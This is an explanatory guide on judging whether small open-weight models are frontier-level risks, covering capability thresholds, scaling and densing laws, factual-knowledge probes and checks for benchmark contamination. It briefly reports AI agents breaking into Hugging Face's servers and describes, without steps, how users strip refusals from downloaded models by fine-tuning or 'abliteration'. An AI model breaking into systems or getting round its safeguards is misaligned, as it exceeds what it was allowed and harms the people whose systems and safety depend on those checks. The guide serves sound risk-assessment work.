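# How to judge whether a small open-weight AI model is a frontier-level risk

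## What it means to ask whether an open-weight model is a frontier-level risk

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Users of a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, can only send text to a server and get text back. The frontier consists of the most capable models at a given time, open or closed. Developers and governments worry that models near the frontier could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a protected computer network. Developers can put safeguards around these abilities and monitor their use in a closed model, but mostly not in an open one, so someone has to judge how dangerous an open model is before its release.

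That judgement is difficult for compact models, which have up to about 40 billion parameters and can run, in compressed form, on one consumer graphics card. Some now get test scores that only the largest models reached a year or so before. Their scores and size suggest different levels of risk, and neither settles whether a model could give serious help with an attack.

### Parameters, training compute and tests

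A language model is in practice a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. During training, software feeds the model text in small fragments called tokens, each a short word or a piece of one, and adjusts the weights so that the model predicts the next token better. In a report on open models that a 2023 executive order required, the US telecommunications agency NTIA says that the weights determine a model's behaviour. Anyone who has the weights file and ordinary software to run it can use the model.

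In a dense model, every parameter takes part in processing every token. A mixture-of-experts model divides most of its parameters into blocks, called experts, and uses only a few of these blocks for each token. Its total parameters are all the ones it stores, and its active parameters are the ones it uses for a given token. Kimi K3, which the Beijing laboratory Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 896 experts and selects 16 of them per token. Its model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion total parameters and 104 billion active ones, less than 4% of the total. The model needs enough memory to hold all its parameters, but the amount of arithmetic per token depends on the active ones.

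Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that a developer spends on training. A rule of thumb gives it closely enough for most purposes:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per active parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes roughly twice as much arithmetic, which adds four more. The rule leaves out some smaller amounts of computation, such as the extra work of relating distant parts of a long text. Some laws use training compute as a trigger, but this input is only loosely related to what a model can do.

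A model's ability has to be tested, and there are two kinds of test. General benchmarks are standard tests of knowledge, reasoning or coding that were not designed to measure danger. GPQA Diamond, which developers often quote, has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics at about doctoral level. Each has four options, so guessing earns about 25%. Dangerous-capability tests cover the skills that a specific severe harm requires. An evaluator might ask a model to find out why a virology experiment failed, or to work its way through a simulated company network. The two kinds overlap, since a model that knows no biology will do badly at both. But a model that can pick the right answer from four may still be unable to help a person through weeks of failed laboratory work.

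### Two senses of frontier-level risk

"Frontier-level risk" can mean two things, and disputes about open models often switch between them. In the absolute sense, a model is a frontier-level risk if it reaches a capability threshold, which is a level of dangerous ability that a developer or regulator has decided in advance calls for stronger safeguards. In the relative sense, a model is a frontier-level risk if its dangerous abilities match those of the best current models.

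A good example of a threshold is the "High" level for biological and chemical capability in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the document that sets out when the company will hold a model back until it has adequate safeguards. A model reaches High if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. The details matter:

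- A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. The definition concerns neither trained virologists nor people with no training at all.
- "Known" threats are agents that already exist. Helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new one belongs to a higher level, "Critical".
- "Counterfactual" means in comparison with what the same person could do with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Repeating what a search engine would have found that year does not count.

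The threshold is based on severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse before it externally deploys a model it rates High.

Because the comparison is with 2021, the threshold stays fixed while the frontier advances. A model can therefore be far behind the leaders and still cross a threshold they have already crossed. In November 2025, the second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), from the panel chaired by Yoshua Bengio, put the lag of open-weight models behind leading closed ones at less than a year. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the lag in days, using an index that combines general benchmarks. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level that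 a publicly available closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The leading closed model scored 368. An index of general ability gives only a hint about dangerous ability, and Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Still, if the frontier passed a threshold a year ago, a three-month lag is no reason to think that open-weight models remain below it.

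In cybersecurity, a model could be a full level below the frontier and still be High under OpenAI's framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, designated Astra as the company's first model to meet the Critical threshold for cyberattack capability, which is one level above High. These thresholds can also change. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising the framework. Anyone who writes that a model "does not reach High" should therefore say which version of the definition they are using.

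Conversely, a model could match the frontier on mathematics, for example, and pass no threshold at all. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a partial example, because Moonshot AI removed cybersecurity data from its training to limit misuse. According to Moonshot AI's own figures, reported in Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the model scored 65.7% on the coding test Terminal-Bench 4.0, just behind the 66.4% of the closed model Claude Opus 5.5. It solved 81% of the problems on a cybersecurity test named xdev-bench-hard, against 90.5% for a version without the restrictions. These results suggest that a developer can lower a dangerous ability while leaving coding near the frontier. But the reduction here was less than ten percentage points, and a score of 81% does not prove that the model is below a threshold.

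### What open release changes

A closed model usually has two layers of protection. Its training makes it refuse certain requests, and filters on the company's servers check requests and responses. Someone who downloads a model's weights doesn't get those filters. The French company Mistral warned users of this when it released the weights of Mistral Large 4, according to the Russian-language report *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026). Mistral reports that the model had an average refusal rate of 96.6% on three tests of harmful requests, which it says is the highest of any open model, but it tells anyone who hosts the model to supply their own safeguards.

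A downloaded model keeps its refusals, but users can remove them. They can fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on new examples. NTIA notes that this typically takes far less skill, money and computing power than training a model from scratch. They can also use "abliteration", which alters the model so that it stops refusing. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* found more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated" on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Peter Garraghan told CBS News that every open-weight model has an abliterated version. He has a commercial interest in the issue, having founded a company that helps organisations defend AI systems, and the search count may include many variants of the same model. Even so, modified copies are easy to find.

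Safeguards on closed models also fail. Bengio's panel reported that sophisticated attackers still get past safeguards about half the time if they have ten attempts. But a company that runs its own model can notice the attack, repair the weakness and close the account, while the developer of an open-weight model can't see what people do with it on their own machines. Anthropic banned and reported accounts after it discovered that people had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. CBS News points out that Anthropic could see the misuse partly because its models run on a system it oversees.

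The developer also cannot take the model back. Hugging Face can delete a page, but people who already have the file can pass it on. Mistral released Mixtral 8x7B through BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that no single party controls. An assessor therefore has to judge the model as if its safeguards were absent. The assessor also has to allow for methods of improving it that nobody has invented yet, because copies will still be there when somebody does.

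### What small size adds

"Open" and "small" are separate properties. Many small models are closed, and the strongest open models of 2026 are very large. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, the same as Kimi K3, and Mistral Large 4 has a trillion. Raschka's 93-day figure is for a model roughly 90 times as large as a typical compact one, so it cannot show how far behind the frontier a compact model is.

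A small open-weight model may well be less capable than a large one, but it is available to more people and leaves fewer traces. The weights of Kimi K3 took up 1.56 terabytes at release (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). Running them requires a set of data-centre processors, which most people would have to rent, and a company that rents out processors can receive complaints and cut off a customer. NTIA similarly notes that large models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, which affects how well legal tools such as takedown requests work. The owner of a small model can run it at home and offline, without such a company, and can fine-tune it for much less money.

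The same properties account for much of the good that open models do. A hospital can use one without sending patient records to anybody, and a laboratory can study its internal workings. In Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), Raffi Krikorian describes farmers in East Africa who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model small enough to run on the phone without a signal. CBS News reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, Hugging Face turned to open-weight models to investigate because the safeguards on advanced closed models misclassified its reverse engineering as an attack. More than 70 companies argued in a July 2026 letter that open models help defenders, though Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, doubts that openness makes safeguards easier to develop. Withholding a harmless model therefore deprives people of useful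 tools.

### Two errors and an example

An assessor can mistake a high score for evidence of danger. The Wire China reported that within a day of its release, Kimi K3 displaced Anthropic's most advanced model at the top of a well-known leaderboard for front-end coding, the work of building the visible parts of websites and apps. That result was very weak evidence about whether the model could help someone develop pathogens, and not much better evidence about whether it could help them break into networks.

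The other error is to assume that a small model is safe. OpenAI's definition of High contains no parameter count. If a small model could coach a novice through making a known biological agent, it would be High, even if it ran on modest hardware. This error is harder to repair because a developer can't recall published weights, whereas it can still release a model it held back by mistake.

We can illustrate the arithmetic of an assessment with a hypothetical dense model that has 30 billion parameters, was trained on 36 trillion tokens, and scores 80% on GPQA Diamond. Its training compute would be 6 × (30 × 10⁹) × (36 × 10¹²), or about 6.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At 16 bits per parameter, a common format, its weights would take up 60 GB. Compressing them to 4 bits per parameter, usually with some loss of accuracy, would reduce that to 30 billion × 4 ÷ 8 = 15 billion bytes, or 15 GB. The compressed weights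 would fit on a consumer graphics card with 24 GB of memory, leaving some room for working data.

| | Example model (invented) | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 30 billion | 2.8 trillion |
| Active parameters | 30 billion | 104 billion |
| Size of the weights | 15 GB | 1,560 GB |
| GPQA Diamond | 80% | 93.5% |

Kimi K3 has about 93 times as many parameters as the example model but uses only about three and a half times as many for each token, so it helps to check which count a headline refers to. Moonshot AI reported Kimi K3's GPQA Diamond score itself. The table doesn't show whether either model could help a novice make a weapon.

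To find that out for the example model, an assessor first works out what its size implies and checks whether the 80% is genuine. The assessor then tests the model for dangerous capabilities and estimates how much more a determined misuser could get out of it. Next, the assessor compares the result with what people can already download or use, and looks up which legal duties apply, before deciding whether and how to release the weights.

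## What a model's size says about its abilities

The example model has 30 billion parameters, and Kimi K3 has about 93 times as many. A few years ago, this difference would have been strong evidence of which model was more capable. An assessor can now learn little from it about how well either model reasons or writes code, because developers have found ways to make models of a given size much better at both. Size is still a good guide to how many facts a model can recall without looking them up.

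### Why size once predicted ability

During training, developers track a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. The loss is low when the model gives a high probability to the words that actually come next. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI showed that loss falls smoothly as models get larger and train on more text. Regularities of this kind became known as scaling laws. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, use a common form:

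loss = a/Nᵅ + b/Dᵝ

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other four symbols are constants that researchers estimate from a series of training runs. A larger N shrinks the first term, and a larger D shrinks the second. As long as developers used similar data and methods, the constants changed slowly and the bigger model was usually better. Developers therefore built bigger models, such as OpenAI's GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters and Google's PaLM with 540 billion.

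The same formula shows how the link between size and ability could weaken. A developer can lower a small model's loss by raising D, and better data or methods change the formula's constants.

### What loosened the link

Developers began to train small models for much longer and on cleaner text. Meta trained its first Llama models on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion carefully cleaned ones. The extra training makes commercial sense because running a popular model now costs more than training it, and a small model is cheaper to run. The example model was trained on 36 trillion tokens, or 1,200 per parameter. Xiao and colleagues used at most 60 per parameter for the small models they trained to estimate their scaling law.

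Distillation means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a version of Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 that it had trained on answers from its own, far larger R1. In a table by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, the distilled model scores 62% on GPQA Diamond and Alibaba's own version scores 47%. Distillation doesn't always work this well. Xiao and colleagues compared several models that developers had shrunk by distillation or by cutting out parameters, and only one of them, Google's Gemma 2 9B, did better for its size than the original. They suspect the developers trained the others too little.

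In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. This method works best where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding. Microsoft's phi-4, which has about 15 billion parameters, scored 57.5% on GPQA Diamond in December 2024. Less than five months later, Microsoft released a version trained further on worked solutions and with reinforcement learning, which scored 68.9%.

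A model can also do more computation when it answers by writing out a long chain of reasoning first. Some models have a "thinking" mode for this that users can switch on or off. On a test of academic knowledge described in *Encyclo-K* (2025), Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 25.6% with the mode off and 31.6% with it on, using the same weights.

### The densing law

Xiao and colleagues tried to measure how fast all this was happening. They define a model's capability density as the size of the reference model that would match its score, divided by its actual size. They estimate it in four steps:

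1. They trained six small reference models, with between 5 million and 800 million parameters, and fitted the formula above to them. The loss they used measures how well a model predicts the correct answers to test questions, including worked reasoning that GPT-4o wrote for each one.
2. Models this small mostly guess on real tests. To get from loss to test scores, the researchers therefore fitted an S-shaped curve to larger, well-trained models from a family called MiniCPM-3.
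3. For any other model, they read the curve backwards from its test score to a loss. They then read the formula backwards from that loss to the number of parameters a reference model would need if it had trained on a trillion tokens. This number is the model's effective size.
4. They divided the effective size by the actual size.

MiniCPM-3-4B has 4 billion parameters and a density of about 3, so it performs about as well as a reference model with about 12 billion parameters. The first Llama models, released in February 2023, had densities below 0.1.

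Across 29 open models, the highest density at each date grew exponentially:

ln(highest density) = A × t + B

where t is the number of days since the release of the first Llama. The fit gave A ≈ 0.0073, and the doubling time is ln 2 ÷ 0.0073, or about 95 days. The researchers later published a version with 51 models released up to April 2025. Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"* gives its doubling time as 3.5 months.

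At that rate, density doubles three times in ten and a half months, an eightfold increase. A model with about 9 billion parameters should then match the scores of the best 70-billion-parameter model from the start of that period. Real cases have come close to the trend. About four months after Mistral 7B was released, MiniCPM-1-2.4B matched it with 35% of the parameters. With a 95-day doubling time, it would have been expected to need about 40%.

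### Why the trend is a poor basis for forecasts

The law is based on five benchmarks. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on school and professional subjects, BBH has logic puzzles, MATH has competition problems, and HumanEval and MBPP have short programming exercises. None of them requires a model to finish a long task or find out why an experiment failed. The law also describes only the best model for its size at each date, and a new compact model may perform well below that level.

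Extrapolating the law over even three years gives absurd results. Density doubles a little over ten times in that period, a gain of about 1,250-fold. A model with 56 million parameters should therefore now match the best 70-billion-parameter model of three years ago. But Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, points out that developers seldom publish benchmark scores for even 135- or 270-million-parameter models, because these score near random. Li illustrates the law with a 7-billion-parameter model of 2026 matching a 70-billion-parameter one of 2023, which is a large gain, but tenfold rather than 1,250-fold.

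Part of the measured growth in density may also be unsustainable. If density rose because developers spent more and more computation on small models, its growth will slow when they run short of text or money. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) raise this objection in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, and add that the law was calibrated on a family of tiny in-house models. Some of the researchers who proposed the law work for ModelBest, the company behind MiniCPM, so they have an interest in showing that small models do well. They acknowledge that some developers tune their models to benchmarks, which inflates the scores.

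A different kind of test shows slower progress. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) measures how far a model's predictions can compress text, which is hard to prepare for when the text is new. In July 2026, Google's Gemma 4 31B compressed the samples to 6.00% of their original size. Gemma 3 27B, about a year older and slightly smaller, compressed them to 6.30%. Small differences in compression can accompany large differences in test scores, so this result doesn't refute the law. But it is a reason to doubt that models of this size became many times better at everything in a year.

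### Facts take up room

Li thinks the densing law holds for skills such as reasoning and following instructions, but not for factual knowledge. These skills are procedures, and a better training method can pack a procedure into fewer parameters. But a model cannot work out a fact such as the year a museum opened from other information it has stored. Even if it can narrow the year to between 1500 and 2025, it still has to store about 9 bits of information to pick the right one out of about 500 years, since 2⁹ is 512.

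In the experiments Li cites, language models could store roughly 2 to 3.6 bits of knowledge per parameter. At that rate, the example model, whose compressed file is 15 GB, could store 60 to 108 billion bits (7.5 to 13.5 GB) if it used every parameter for storage. It can store less knowledge than that in practice because it also needs parameters for grammar and reasoning.

To test the idea, Li wrote 1,400 factual questions in seven tiers of obscurity. Many ask when an institution was founded, or ask for a computer scientist's field and one piece of their work. Li used six models to set the boundaries between the tiers. A question belongs to the third tier, for example, if the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 answers it correctly and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 does not. A model's score is its average share of correct answers across the tiers.

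Li then compared the scores of 93 open-weight models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters. Scores rose by about 16 percentage points for every tenfold increase in size. Size accounted for 91% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.910).

Next, Li added release dates, using 100 open-weight models from September 2023 to June 2026. In this fit, a tenfold increase in size corresponded to a gain of 14.9 points. If the densing law applied to facts, models of a fixed size should have gained about 1.3 points a month. The estimated gain was 0.13 points a month (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.33), so the true gain may well be zero. Newer small models recall about as many facts as older ones of the same size.

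Li repeated the analysis for four common benchmarks, using the scores that developers had published:

| Benchmark | Models | Variation explained by size (R²) | Gain per month at a fixed size |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 10 | 0.90 | 0.03 points |
| MMLU | 30 | 0.71 | 0.58 points |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) | 25 | 0.69 | 0.82 points |
| GPQA Diamond | 30 | 0.52 | 1.99 points |

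GPQA Diamond depends most on reasoning, and scores on it improved fastest, by two points a month, or 24 a year. The example model's 80% therefore means little to an assessor who doesn't know when the model came out. The trend cannot continue for long, because LG's 32-billion-parameter EXAONE 4.0 scored 74% in July 2025, and adding two points a month to that would put scores above 100% by September 2026.

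For the example model, we can use the slope from the second fit. A trillion-parameter model is about 33 times as large, and the expected gap is

14.9 × log₁₀(1,000 ÷ 30) ≈ 14.9 × 1.52 ≈ 23 points

On the line from the first fit, a typical 30-billion-parameter model answers about 48% of the questions and a trillion-parameter model about 72%, a gap of 24 points. Compact models would catch up with today's trillion-parameter models in about a year and a half under the densing law, but would need almost six years at the highest rate within Li's confidence interval.

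### Total and active parameters

A model stores facts in its parameters, so we should expect a mixture-of-experts model's knowledge to depend on its total parameter count. Li found some support for this among 41 such models, where total parameters predicted the score better than active parameters did (R² of 0.67 against 0.41).

The difference is probably smaller than these figures suggest. Sturb and LawrenceC point out that most of these models have between 10 and 40 billion active parameters, and a narrow range lowers R² by itself. In an earlier version of the data, they found that the typical error was only about 13% larger with active parameters.

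The distinction between total and active parameters matters for compact models too. According to *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has 35 billion total parameters and 3 billion active ones. An assessor should expect it to know about as much as a dense 35-billion-parameter model, not a 3-billion-parameter one.

### How far to trust the knowledge result

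*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* is a preprint by one person, Li, the chief scientist of the start-up Pine AI. Li told Sturb and LawrenceC that he had produced the first version with AI agents in about four days and that nobody had reviewed it before he posted it. A serious error in the code inflated small models' scores. The paper said that a model's score in a tier could fall below zero if it gave many wrong answers, but the code rounded negative scores up to zero. Sturb and LawrenceC also judged that 9.4% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. After they corrected both problems, the estimated size of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 fell from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion.

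The finding that models of a fixed size have not gained factual knowledge over time held up much better when Sturb and LawrenceC repeated the analysis with several adjustments, such as allowing for differences between developers. The monthly gain stayed within 0.4 points of zero each time. Li has since stopped penalising wrong answers and removed 89 questions.

Even the revised test is imprecise for a single model. Its size estimates have a 90% error band of about a factor of three in either direction, so a model that scores like a typical 30-billion-parameter one could have anywhere from 9 to 96 billion parameters. That band is equivalent to about 8 points of score either way. The 23-point gap is therefore an average, and a particular pair of models could differ by considerably more or less.

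Refusals can also hide knowledge. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 scored 21.5 points lower than its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and refused 85% of the fifth-tier questions, up from 15%. Li thinks most of the drop reflects caution, although he cannot prove it. Users can remove an open-weight model's refusals, so a low score from a model that often refuses is only a lower bound on its knowledge.

### Good reasoning with a poor memory

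Microsoft's phi-4 is an early example of how a model can be strong at reasoning but weaker on factual knowledge. In Epoch's table, it scores 57.5% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 49% for GPT-4o. On Li's factual questions, GPT-4o scored 65.4%, while an open-weight model of phi-4's size would typically score about 43%. That 43% is projected from size, not measured on phi-4. If it is roughly right, phi-4 was about 22 points behind GPT-4o on plain facts, despite being 8.5 points ahead on hard science questions.

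The split between memory and reasoning is less clear on tests that require both. A 2025 version of Qwen3-30B-A3B trailed GPT-5 by 14 points on GPQA Diamond, where it scored 71%, and by about 17 points on Encyclo-K, where it scored 40.6%. A thinking mode raises scores on Encyclo-K, so the test doesn't measure only memory.

Compact models from 2026 are good at coding, which is mostly procedure. *You don't need long context* (2026) tested compressed versions of several open-weight models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. Qwen 3.6 27B solved 68.6% of them and Gemma 4 31B solved 65.2%. Consumer graphics cards often have little memory to spare for context, but Qwen still solved 65% with its context limited to 16,000 tokens. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, where a model has to complete tasks by typing commands into a computer, Qwen scored 43.8% and Gemma 40.4%. The SWE-bench problems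 are public, so the models may have seen some of them in training, which could account for part of their scores on that test. Fixing a known fault in a program is also a different task from breaking into a network, though it is more similar to it than answering science questions is.

### How far consumer hardware trails the frontier

Epoch combined these trends, using data up to August 2025, and estimated that anyone with a top gaming card, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090 at under $2,500, could run models that matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, EXAONE 4.0 came within a point of the GPQA Diamond score that OpenAI's o1 had reached seven months before.

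Epoch warns that developers of small open models are more likely to optimise them for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. Li's results also suggest caution, because an estimate based on tests like GPQA Diamond reflects the abilities that improve fastest at a fixed size. The lag in factual knowledge must be much longer.

The estimate is also more than a year old. More recently, in December 2026, the best open-weight model of any size was 93 days behind the leading closed models on Raschka's index, so every compact model was at least that far behind. An assessor can work out a particular model's lag directly by finding when the frontier first reached the same score. In Epoch's table, the first model above 80% on GPQA Diamond is Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, from March 2025. If the example model came out at the end of 2026, it would be about 21 months behind on that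 test.

The trend comes mostly from improvements in the models, and better graphics cards add little. The computing power that a given sum buys doubles only about every 2.1 years. Xiao and colleagues calculated that this shortens the doubling time for what a chip of a fixed price can run from 3.3 months (about 100 days) to 88 days. An assessor therefore can't expect hardware prices to slow the trend.

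### What size still limits, and what search can supply

Size still limits how many facts a model can recall unaided, and the limit is tightest for obscure ones. Thinking for longer hardly helps, because a model cannot reason its way to a fact it never stored. In Li's tests, longer thinking added 2.3 points on average and nothing on the most obscure questions.

Size limits the breadth of a model's knowledge, but a misuser may need only one narrow field. A thousand-page virology textbook contains about 3 million characters, or 3 MB of plain text. By the estimate above, the example model could store at least 7.5 GB, which is 2,500 times as much. Models memorise inefficiently, and usually learn a fact only if it appears in many documents. But a developer who chose the training text for a single field could produce a small model that knows that field well but still does badly on Li's questions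 about bridges and sports clubs.

A small model is also likely to give wrong answers without any sign of doubt. When Google's smaller Gemma models failed to answer one of Li's more obscure questions correctly, they gave a wrong answer 89 to 97% of the time instead of declining. A novice in a laboratory could lose weeks to such a mistake. This reduces the danger somewhat, but an assessor shouldn't rely on it, because the user can check the answers against other sources or let the model do so.

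Search tools can supply much of the knowledge a small model lacks. Earlier research that Li cites found that looking up less popular facts works where relying on a model's memory fails. The model then has to read the results, compare sources and apply them to the problem, which are the skills compact models have gained fastest. Using a search engine creates records that a misuser might want to avoid, but they could download a collection of papers beforehand and let the model search it offline, since a cheap disk holds far more text than any compact model can memorize.

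Search cannot supply knowledge that nobody has written down, such as the feel for a technique that people acquire at the laboratory bench. It also helps less when the model knows too little to recognise what to look for. To find out how much these gaps matter, evaluators need to test the model with its tools, as they do in some biology tests that let models browse the web.

A small model's limited recall is even less reassuring under OpenAI's definition of High, because facts that a search engine could have found in 2021 don't count towards it. The ability to turn those facts into a workable plan and to work out why an experiment failed could count. That ability depends heavily on reasoning, and a size of 30 billion parameters is no evidence that the example model lacks it.

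## Checking whether the benchmark scores can be trusted

The example model's developer reports a score of 80% on GPQA Diamond. If the score is sound, the model answers hard science questions about as well as the best model of March 2025 did. But the developer may have chosen settings that raise the score, the score may be high by chance, or the training data may have contained the questions. An assessor can check for these problems in six ways: rerun the benchmark, calculate the margin of error, search for leaked questions, try reworded and new questions, run tests that cannot have been in the training data, and compare the model's scores across subjects.

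### Leaked questions, tuning and narrow skill

Contamination means that a model's training data contains test questions, answers or close variants. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) introduces the word "benchleaking" for when a benchmark's own questions get into the data, so that the model recalls answers instead of working them out. In "benchmaxxing", a developer trains the model heavily on similar questions or tunes it to the test's answer format, without using the test itself.

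A high score can also reflect a real skill that happens to be narrow. A model that is excellent at organic chemistry and mediocre at everything else deserves its chemistry score, but that score is a poor guide to its other abilities. Further tests should give different results in each case:

| Reason for the high score | New questions in the same format | A different kind of test in the same subject |
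|---|---|---|
| Leaked questions | Lower | Lower |
| Heavy training on the format | Similar or somewhat lower | Lower |
| Narrow but real skill | Similar | Similar |

Models often fit more than one row. For example, training a model on thousands of chemistry practice questions will probably teach it some chemistry as well as the question format.

### Reproducing the score

The assessor should first run the benchmark with the developer's stated settings, including the exact model version, the prompt wording, the number of worked examples in the prompt, whether thinking mode is on, and the maximum answer length. The assessor also needs to know whether the developer tested the 16-bit version of the example model or the compressed 4-bit version, which might score lower.

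A model's benchmark score depends partly on how the test is run. *GAPERON* (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of French-English models trained at Inria, a French research institute. One of these models, with 8 billion parameters, scored 51.9% on MMLU with five worked examples in the prompt and 43.9% with none. The researchers ran each test of their chat models with and without the usual chat formatting and reported the higher score. This is a sensible way to find out what a model knows, but the result can't be fairly compared with another developer's single run.

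If the assessor can't reproduce the score, the developer may have left a setting out of its report, or the software that runs the model may have a fault. A successful reproduction rules out a misreported score, but it can't detect contamination, because a model that has memorised the answers will get the same high score every time.

### The margin of error

GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, and a different set of equally hard questions would have given a somewhat different score. The usual formula for the 95% margin of error is

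margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

where p is the score as a fraction and n is the number of questions. For the example model, √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 198) is about 0.028, and multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.056, or 5.6 points. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from 74.4% to 85.6%. OpenAI's o1 had reached roughly the lower figure by December 2024. The margin alone could therefore change the model's lag behind the frontier on this test from 21 months to 24.

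When we compare two models, both scores are uncertain, so the difference between them has its own margin of error. Kimi K3 scored 93.5%, which is 13.5 points above the example model. The margin on that difference is about 6.5 points, so the gap is unlikely to be chance. If another model scored 76%, it would be 4 points below the example model with a margin of about 8 points, and an assessor couldn't tell from the two totals which model was better. Comparing the models question by question would narrow the margin, because both answer the same hard questions.

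Repeated runs help a little. Epoch AI runs each model through GPQA Diamond 16 times, which averages out the randomness in the model's answers but doesn't add any questions. To reduce the margin of error around a score of 80% to 2 points, a test would need more than 1,500 questions. The margin is wider for mathematics competitions such as the AIME, which has only 30 problems a year, giving a score of 80% a margin of about 14 points.

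The formula covers only chance. It gives a model that has seen the answers the same margin as one that has not.

### Searching the training data

The developer can look for test questions in the training data directly. Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *IronLLM*, report such a check for a very small model, with 654 million parameters, which the Chinese company Xpeng built for robots and cars. They used two methods:

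1. In the 6.2 trillion tokens of pretraining data, they looked for five-word sequences that also occur in the test questions, and gave rare sequences more weight. They combined the overlap with the question (75%) and the overlap with the answer (25%) into one score. A combined score of at least 0.8, or an answer overlap of at least 0.5, counted as contamination. They settled borderline cases by hand.
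2. In the fine-tuning data, they looked for instructions similar in meaning to a test question, even if the wording was different. A language model and then a person reviewed each close match.

The researchers then recalculated the scores without the flagged questions, and the results on eight benchmarks changed by between −1.7 and +2.3 points. The largest fall was from 78.6% to 76.9% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Scores on the programming test MBPP rose from 45.0% to 47.3%, perhaps because the flagged problems were harder than average.

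An assessor should welcome a report like this, and ask the example model's developer for one. But the search by meaning covered only the fine-tuning data, so both methods could have missed a reworded question in the much larger pretraining data. The results table gives the scores but not the number of questions flagged. Outsiders also can't repeat the search without the training data, which developers of open-weight models seldom publish.

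Developers can contaminate their training data with test questions without meaning to. Test questions circulate on the web, and developers use automatic filters to pick out high-quality pages for training. Godey and colleagues found that these filters tend to rate leaked test questions very highly. So a developer who is only trying to improve the data can end up with more contamination.

### Searching the model itself

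An assessor without the training data can look for signs that the model has memorised the test. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* tested four base models, which have been pretrained but not yet trained to act as assistants. The researchers gave each model some solved examples and a test question, as in a normal evaluation, but let it keep writing after its answer. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base answered one programming problem from the HumanEval benchmark and then wrote out the next four in order, with their official solutions and a spelling mistake from the original.

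The researchers checked 20 benchmarks for leaked questions. They counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced the full question, any answer options and the official answer, and none of this was in the prompt. They then marked every leaked question wrong in each model's normal results and called the result the Anti-Hack score.

| Base model | HumanEval leaked | GPQA leaked | Average score | Anti-Hack average |
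|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 34.6% | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 0% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 0% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 0% | 78.0 | 76.5 |

ERNIE went from first place to last. The GPQA column refers to the main GPQA set, from which the Diamond questions are drawn.

Suppose 66 of the 198 Diamond questions had leaked to the example model, and it got all 66 right, along with 92 of the other 132, for a total of 158, or 80%. (These figures are invented.) Its Anti-Hack score would be 92 ÷ 198, or 46%. This is a lower bound on what it would have scored without the leak, because it might have solved many of the leaked questions anyway. If the leaked questions were about as hard as the others, a better estimate would be 92 ÷ 132, or 70%. The margin on that estimate is wider, at 7.8 points, because it is based on fewer questions.

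An exact match of a long question and its answer is strong evidence that a model has memorised them, but the method can occasionally mislead. All four models appeared to have memorised 13 to 14% of WinoGrande, a test made of pairs of nearly identical sentences. A model that sees one sentence of a pair can sometimes produce the other without having memorised it. The method also misses reworded questions and anything a model has memorised but doesn't recite. It works best on base models, which some developers don't release.

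### How well the detection methods work

Most other detection methods measure a model's confidence, assuming it will be higher on text the model was trained on. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten such methods in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* by deliberately contaminating models. They fine-tuned one copy of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on 10,000 clean reasoning examples, and another on the same examples plus half of the questions from six mathematics and science tests, with worked solutions from a stronger model.

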